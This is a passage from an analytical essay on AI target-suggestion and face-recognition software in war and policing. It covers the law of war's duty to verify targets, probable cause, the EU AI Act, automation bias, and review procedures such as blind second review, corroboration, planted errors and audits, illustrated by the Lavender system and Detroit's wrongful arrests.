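The usual definition of a "feasible" precaution is one that is "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf treats this as a comparison, in which an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a slower model would halve the share of wrong suggestions. If two in ten are wrong now, the change would spare 100 people in every 1,000 suggested. If one in 100 is wrong, it would spare five, and a commander could more easily argue that the disadvantage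 of the delay outweighed the benefit.

An army can't make that comparison without knowing how often its software is wrong, so Wolf's first precaution is to measure the error rate. He adds that if the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

The duty also extends to the records that planners rely on. A committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. At Minab, a reviewer could have read the target file carefully and still not found the analyst's note about the school, because it was in an unconnected tool.

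### When there is doubt

Article 50 of the Protocol provides that, in case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar rule for places normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools.

Neither article gives a percentage. As Wolf points out, even a uniform is only a proxy for membership of an army. Many armed groups don't wear one, so software combines several weak signs. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of being a lawful target, one who shows nine has a 75% to 80% probability, and one who shows eight has a 70% probability. The law does not specify which of these probabilities is enough.

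If any doubt at all ruled out an attack, armies could not act on a score or on most other intelligence. But the treaty's rule applies to each individual, so a list's average precision is not enough to decide whether a particular person on it may be attacked. In the invented table for Lavender, the whole list had a precision of 76%, but only 60% of the people added when the threshold was last lowered were members. A commander who knows this has much more reason to doubt that a man is a member if he scores 74 than if he scores 95.

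The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary, both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups. The presumption of civilian status is more contested.

The US Department of Defense's 2015 Law of War Manual rejected that presumption, stating that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The department reversed its position in July 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, explained in Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected "unless the available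 information indicates that they are military objectives", and that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a well-intended mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters. Nothing indicates that the department has since withdrawn the change.

Much depends on the word "indicates". The model in Sami's town is wrong about nearly three in four of the people it suggests. A commander who knew this could hardly claim that a suggestion alone indicates membership, but one who had never asked for the precision might look at 0.87 and honestly believe that it does. A standard that relies on good faith therefore protects Sami much better if somebody has to measure the precision and tell the commander.

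### Whether software weakens the duty to verify

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the reported Israeli systems as a case study. They argue that software now identifies, selects and nominates targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They dispute the common assumption that such systems merely help humans decide.

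In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Bo and Dorsey (2024) note that verifying targets takes time. Gospel reportedly suggests more than 100 targets a day, whereas the Israeli army used to produce about 50 a year. An Israeli source said that officers had no time to "delve deep into the target" because their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated. People under pressure tend to defer to machines and to act when waiting would be wiser, so a human may approve every attack without verifying any of the targets. Bo and Dorsey find it hard to see how soldiers in that position can comply with the law.

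Critics also object to the allowance for civilian deaths. Even if the target is correctly identified, an attack is unlawful when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders must weigh the two for each attack. If officers applied a standing limit of up to 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, as +972 reported, they did not make that assessment.

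The argument relies heavily on anonymous officers' accounts of one war, and it may overstate how much speed matters. The pathologists didn't reverse correct judgments more often under time pressure, and the checks on Lavender's suggestions took 20 seconds because of a rule that nothing else needed checking. The point about volume is stronger, because without software to produce 37,000 names, no commander would have needed such a rule.

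Others expect the same technology to improve compliance. As the ICRC summarises their case, software can analyse more information more quickly, and so help commanders take the precautions the law requires. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that proponents also promise more accurate operations. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why sorting people with software must produce more wrong suggestions than sorting them without it.

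*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the most concrete example, a Palantir targeting application that the US Air Force uses. Its AI tools look for signs of civilians in news reports, aid workers' documents, videos and social media, which analysts rarely have time to review themselves. A search like this might well have found the Minab school's website. Palantir's demonstration is evidence that the tool can find such information, but it doesn't show that the tool has reduced civilian deaths.

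The same software could improve or weaken verification, depending on what an army does with the time it saves. Analysts could spend that time checking targets, but if commanders use it to attack more of them, each one may get less attention than before. Better tools can also raise the legal standard. Once software can compare every site on a list with a recent satellite picture in minutes, an army can hardly argue that the comparison isn't feasible.

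According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian-protection centre shed most of its employees and gave up a database of records. At the same time, it was building an AI assistant meant to make its work faster. The centre belonged to a programme that the Pentagon adopted in 2022 to collect strike data and place advisers with regional commands. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reported in September 2026 that the United States was not sending a delegation to a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had founded with the Netherlands. The Pentagon had earlier told ProPublica that it considers civilian protection in all phases of planning.

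In August 2026 the department claimed "a strong record of compliance with the law of war" in a report to Congress that also acknowledged more than 150 civilian deaths from three air strikes in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes the claim and calls for an investigation of two of those strikes as possible war crimes. Neither account connects the strikes to target-suggestion software. The number of deaths alone can't establish whether the strikes were lawful, because the duty concerns what the planners did to verify their targets.

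### Why a match is not probable cause

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a prudent person to believe the suspect has committed a crime. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court declined to define probable cause as a percentage and held that the belief must be specific to the person arrested.

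A suspicion score fails this test because it does not identify a crime. Chicago's list, for example, estimated who might be involved in a future shooting. Even if such an estimate were perfectly accurate, an officer would have no offence to name in a warrant application.

A face match concerns a particular crime, so the question is how strong the evidence is. Probable cause doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not. In *Pringle*, police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom admitted owning it, and the court upheld the arrest of one of them. But in the invented search of 40 million faces, only about 1% of the people who scored 85 or more were the culprit, which is far below any plausible reading of the standard. The officer who receives an "85% match" and the judge who reads the application usually don't know whether such matches are correct 1% or 80% of the time.

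Angela Lipps's lawsuit alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). The Kentucky judge in Osorio's case has already accepted that an uncorroborated match is not enough.

A judge can enforce that principle only if the application mentions the match. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if an officer knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in the application and the rest of the application would not have justified the warrant. Lower courts have extended this to important omissions. People like Dillon and Osorio may therefore have a remedy, but only after the arrest and only if they find out what the officer left out.

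### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual among binding laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It classes many police and migration tools as high-risk, along with remote biometric identification, such as face searches of camera footage. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

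Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum agencies are the most likely to detain somebody because of a match, but the Act exempts them wherever the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A provision in Article 26 addresses the problem in Lipps's case more directly. When police search recorded footage for a face, they may not make a decision that legally harms a person based on the result alone. They must also document each search in the police file, which gives a defence lawyer a better chance of discovering it than in the United States.

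Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, though police may use software to support an assessment that already rests on verifiable facts.

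The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore buy a system like Lavender without meeting any of the Act's requirements, although the law of war would still govern the army's attacks.

US federal agencies decide for themselves which of their AI systems count as "high impact". Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can challenge the Department of Homeland Security's decision that ELITE is not high impact. The EU AI Act itself lists the main high-risk uses, so agencies have less room to avoid its requirements by classifying a system as lower risk.

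### Voluntary commitments on military AI

Governments have made some promises about military AI that no court can enforce. In the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), they agree to train the people who use or approve such systems, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Kahn and colleagues also cite a May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That text is still a draft, and the talks are about weapons, not software that suggests people to target or detain.

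Bo and Dorsey advised against adding decision-support systems to those talks because a wider scope could delay what progress there is. They suggested the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee instead. The US directive on autonomous weapons also leaves out decision-support systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this omission to the mistaken belief that software preserves human judgment as long as it doesn't fire the weapon.

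The declaration relies on training, but there is little evidence that training works. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but people with a stronger background in AI did not. Warnings alone may not help much either. Kahn and colleagues' *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts for drivers who relied too much on its driving software. Drivers got a written summary that they could ignore, and some of the new safety features were optional. Four months later, US regulators opened an investigation into the update.

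### What each procedure can catch

An agency can also change the review itself. According to Wolf, a reviewer can detect a wrong suggestion either by looking at the data the software used and asking whether the result seems right, or by checking something the software did not use. In Sami's case, the first check could use the call log, and the second could be a visit to his repair shop.

The table shows seven procedures applied to the lieutenant's 67 files. Without them, she spends 20 minutes on each file, about 22 hours in total, and approves 18 members and 19 non-members. All the times are invented.

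| Procedure | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the suggestion | Following the software against evidence in the file | Errors in the records | 22 hours, with 67 other files mixed in |
| Hiding the score and rank | Approving someone because of a high number | Trust in the list as a whole | Almost none |
| A second reviewer working blind | One person's oversight | Errors that both reviewers share | 22 hours |
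| Required corroboration | Wrong records and misread behaviour | Errors behind weak or dependent evidence | 74 hours, at two hours per approved file |
| A ten-minute minimum | Approvals without reading | Reviewers who wait without reading | Up to 11 hours, compared with instant approval |
| Seven planted errors | Inattentive reviewers | Mistakes unlike the planted ones | About 2 hours |
| An audit of 20 approvals | Repeated errors, after the event | The harm already done | 40 hours, at two hours each |

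### Changing what the reviewer sees

The best evidence for making people think before they see advice comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Some had to either decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these participants over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, which may be why few agencies would choose them. The task involved the ingredients of meals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to targeting.

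Giving an answer before seeing the advice doesn't remove the problem. The cadets and the pathologists all did this, and some still abandoned a correct answer after they saw the advice.

Hiding the software's conclusion from the reviewer is also difficult. If the lieutenant receives only files that the software has suggested, she knows what it concluded about each one. To hide this, someone has to mix in the files of people it did not suggest. If it suggested 67 people, adding 67 others doubles her work, and an army officer reads the private records of 67 residents whom nobody suspected. The agency would have to guarantee that these residents suffer no consequences, even if she mistakenly approves one of their files.

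Hiding the score takes far fewer resources. Dror and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2012 by giving 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists during normal casework and varying the position of the correct print. The examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. An agency that uses face recognition could shuffle the candidates and remove their scores before showing the list to a detective.

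Hiding scores from reviewers can withhold useful information. If people who score 95 are members more often than people who score 81, a reviewer who never sees the scores loses a legitimate reason to be more careful with those who score 81. She could record her own judgment before seeing the score, and be required to give a written reason for any later change. Shuffling the list doesn't help when the culprit isn't in the gallery, because every face on the list is then wrong.

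### Adding a second reviewer

The lieutenant misses 19 of the 49 false positives. If a colleague misses the same share and their mistakes are independent, only about seven get past both (19 × 19/49). Precision among the approved names rises from 49% to about 71%, assuming neither officer rejects a real member. If both rely on the same misleading call log, nearly all 19 could get past the colleague too.

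Phillips and colleagues found in a 2018 study that averaging the independent ratings of several forensic face examiners gave more accurate results than examiners working alone. The examiners judged whether two pictures showed the same person, so a police force can't use the result to estimate how often two reviewers would be misled by a lookalike whom software had picked out of 40 million faces.

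The second reviewer has to work without knowing what the first one decided. Otherwise each may rely on the other to do the checking. Sending the second reviewer only the 37 files that the first approved would save ten hours, but it would also reveal that decision, so he needs some of the rejected files as well.

### Requiring outside evidence

Corroboration is the only one of these procedures that can reveal an error in the records. Its value depends on how many innocent people would also fit the new evidence. If a face match has a precision of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 that the man is the culprit. Suppose the culprit certainly lived near the shop, as do one in ten innocent lookalikes. Learning that the man lives nearby multiplies the odds by ten, but he is still about 90% likely to be innocent. If phone records instead put him at the shop during the theft, and only one innocent lookalike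 in 10,000 would have been there by chance, the odds become about 100 to 1 that he is guilty.

Either fact would satisfy a rule that requires "additional evidence". A better rule would require evidence that would be unlikely if the person were innocent. It would also require officers to record where that evidence came from and to look for evidence in the person's favour, such as Richardson's time sheets.

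The Lipps case is some evidence that requiring corroboration works in practice. West Fargo's investigator reportedly sought no warrant because the match was uncorroborated. The Lavender case suggests that such a requirement can weaken in wartime. The Israeli army reportedly halved its requirement for human intelligence when the war began and sometimes ignored what remained of it. Corroboration takes longer than any other check before action, so commanders who want more names will probably drop it first.

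### Setting a minimum review time

A minimum review time stops reviewers from approving files they haven't opened, but it doesn't ensure that they read them. Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance on advice in a group that included participants who had to wait for it, so a pause may help by itself. However, hurrying the pathologists did not increase their wrong reversals.

A minimum review time can also limit the number of files reviewed. At ten minutes per file, one reviewer can complete at most 48 files in an eight-hour day. The minimum might have changed little for the Israeli officer who checked Lavender's suggestions, since he reviewed dozens of people a day and had to check only whether each was a man. Listening for a man's voice for ten minutes would not have revealed that the man was a rescue worker.

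### Planting errors and auditing samples

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. One reason is that people overlook things they seldom see. In an experiment published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, participants missed 7% of the objects they were searching for when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Someone who reviews the output of very accurate software may overlook errors for the same reason, since almost every file she opens is correct, and planting errors in the files gives her a reason to keep looking.

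Planted files, which contain deliberately wrong suggestions, also let an agency measure the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer catches, which it otherwise can't see. A few files are not enough, because a reviewer who catches four of seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 90%. The agency would have to collect results over many weeks. The planted files need to resemble real mistakes, and the system must withdraw them before anyone acts on an approval.

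An audit checks real decisions afterwards, preferably against evidence that the reviewer did not have. Even if an auditor finds no errors in a random sample of *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For a sample of 60 approvals, that upper limit is 5%, or 1,850 people on a list of 37,000.

An audit's result, like that of the Israeli army's check of Lavender, applies only to the threshold, software and definitions in use when the auditor drew the sample. An agency would have to repeat the audit after changing any of them, and it needs to keep the records that an audit requires.

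### Detroit after Robert Williams

Detroit has tried several of these remedies in turn. In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop there. State police ran a still from the surveillance video through facial recognition software, which suggested Robert Williams from an old driver's licence photograph. Detroit police then put Williams in a photo line-up for a security contractor, who picked him although she had seen the theft only on video.

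Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors then dropped the case. He later found a video he had posted from his drive home at around the time of the theft.

This line-up was even weaker evidence than most. A witness's memory of a crime is evidence that the software did not use, but the contractor only repeated the software's comparison of the surveillance footage with a photograph of Williams.

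Detroit's written policy that a face recognition match was only a lead did not protect Porcha Woodruff, whom officers arrested for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a match and a line-up. That August, police chief James White announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect could have committed the crime, and that two captains would review any warrant application in a case involving face recognition. Because both captains read the same application, neither can notice what the detective left out, so their reviews are not independent.

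In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to rules that a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a line-up.
- They may not put a person in a line-up because of a match unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
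- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups is the most important change, because it prevents the misleading evidence from being created. It would have required the detective in Williams's case to find something connecting Williams to the shop before showing anyone his picture. Police would probably have found nothing, since he was not there. The rule would also have prevented the line-up that led to Woodruff's arrest, if the match was all that police had against her.

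The rules don't specify how strong the independent evidence must be. A detective could argue that a suspect's address near the shop links him to the crime, although thousands of other people live nearby. The rules also don't require anyone to hide the software's suggestion from the detective, who may interpret an ambiguous fact differently once he believes he has the right man.

There is apparently no published evaluation of their effect. The three known wrongful arrests in Detroit, of Michael Oliver, Williams and Woodruff, all happened before the settlement, and none from the 28 months since has become public. This is encouraging but weak evidence. At the earlier rate of three arrests in five years, about 1.4 would be expected in 28 months, and there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing none by luck. Such cases also take most of a year to become public, and leaving out the last ten months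 raises that chance to about 40%.

The audit could provide better evidence, because it covers warrants from both before and after the line-up rule. For each application, an auditor could remove the match and everything derived from it, then check whether the rest still showed probable cause. If the share that did rose sharply after June 2024, the rule probably changed what detectives do. Any harm from the rule would be harder to find, because when a detective had the right man but could not corroborate the match, there was no warrant to audit.
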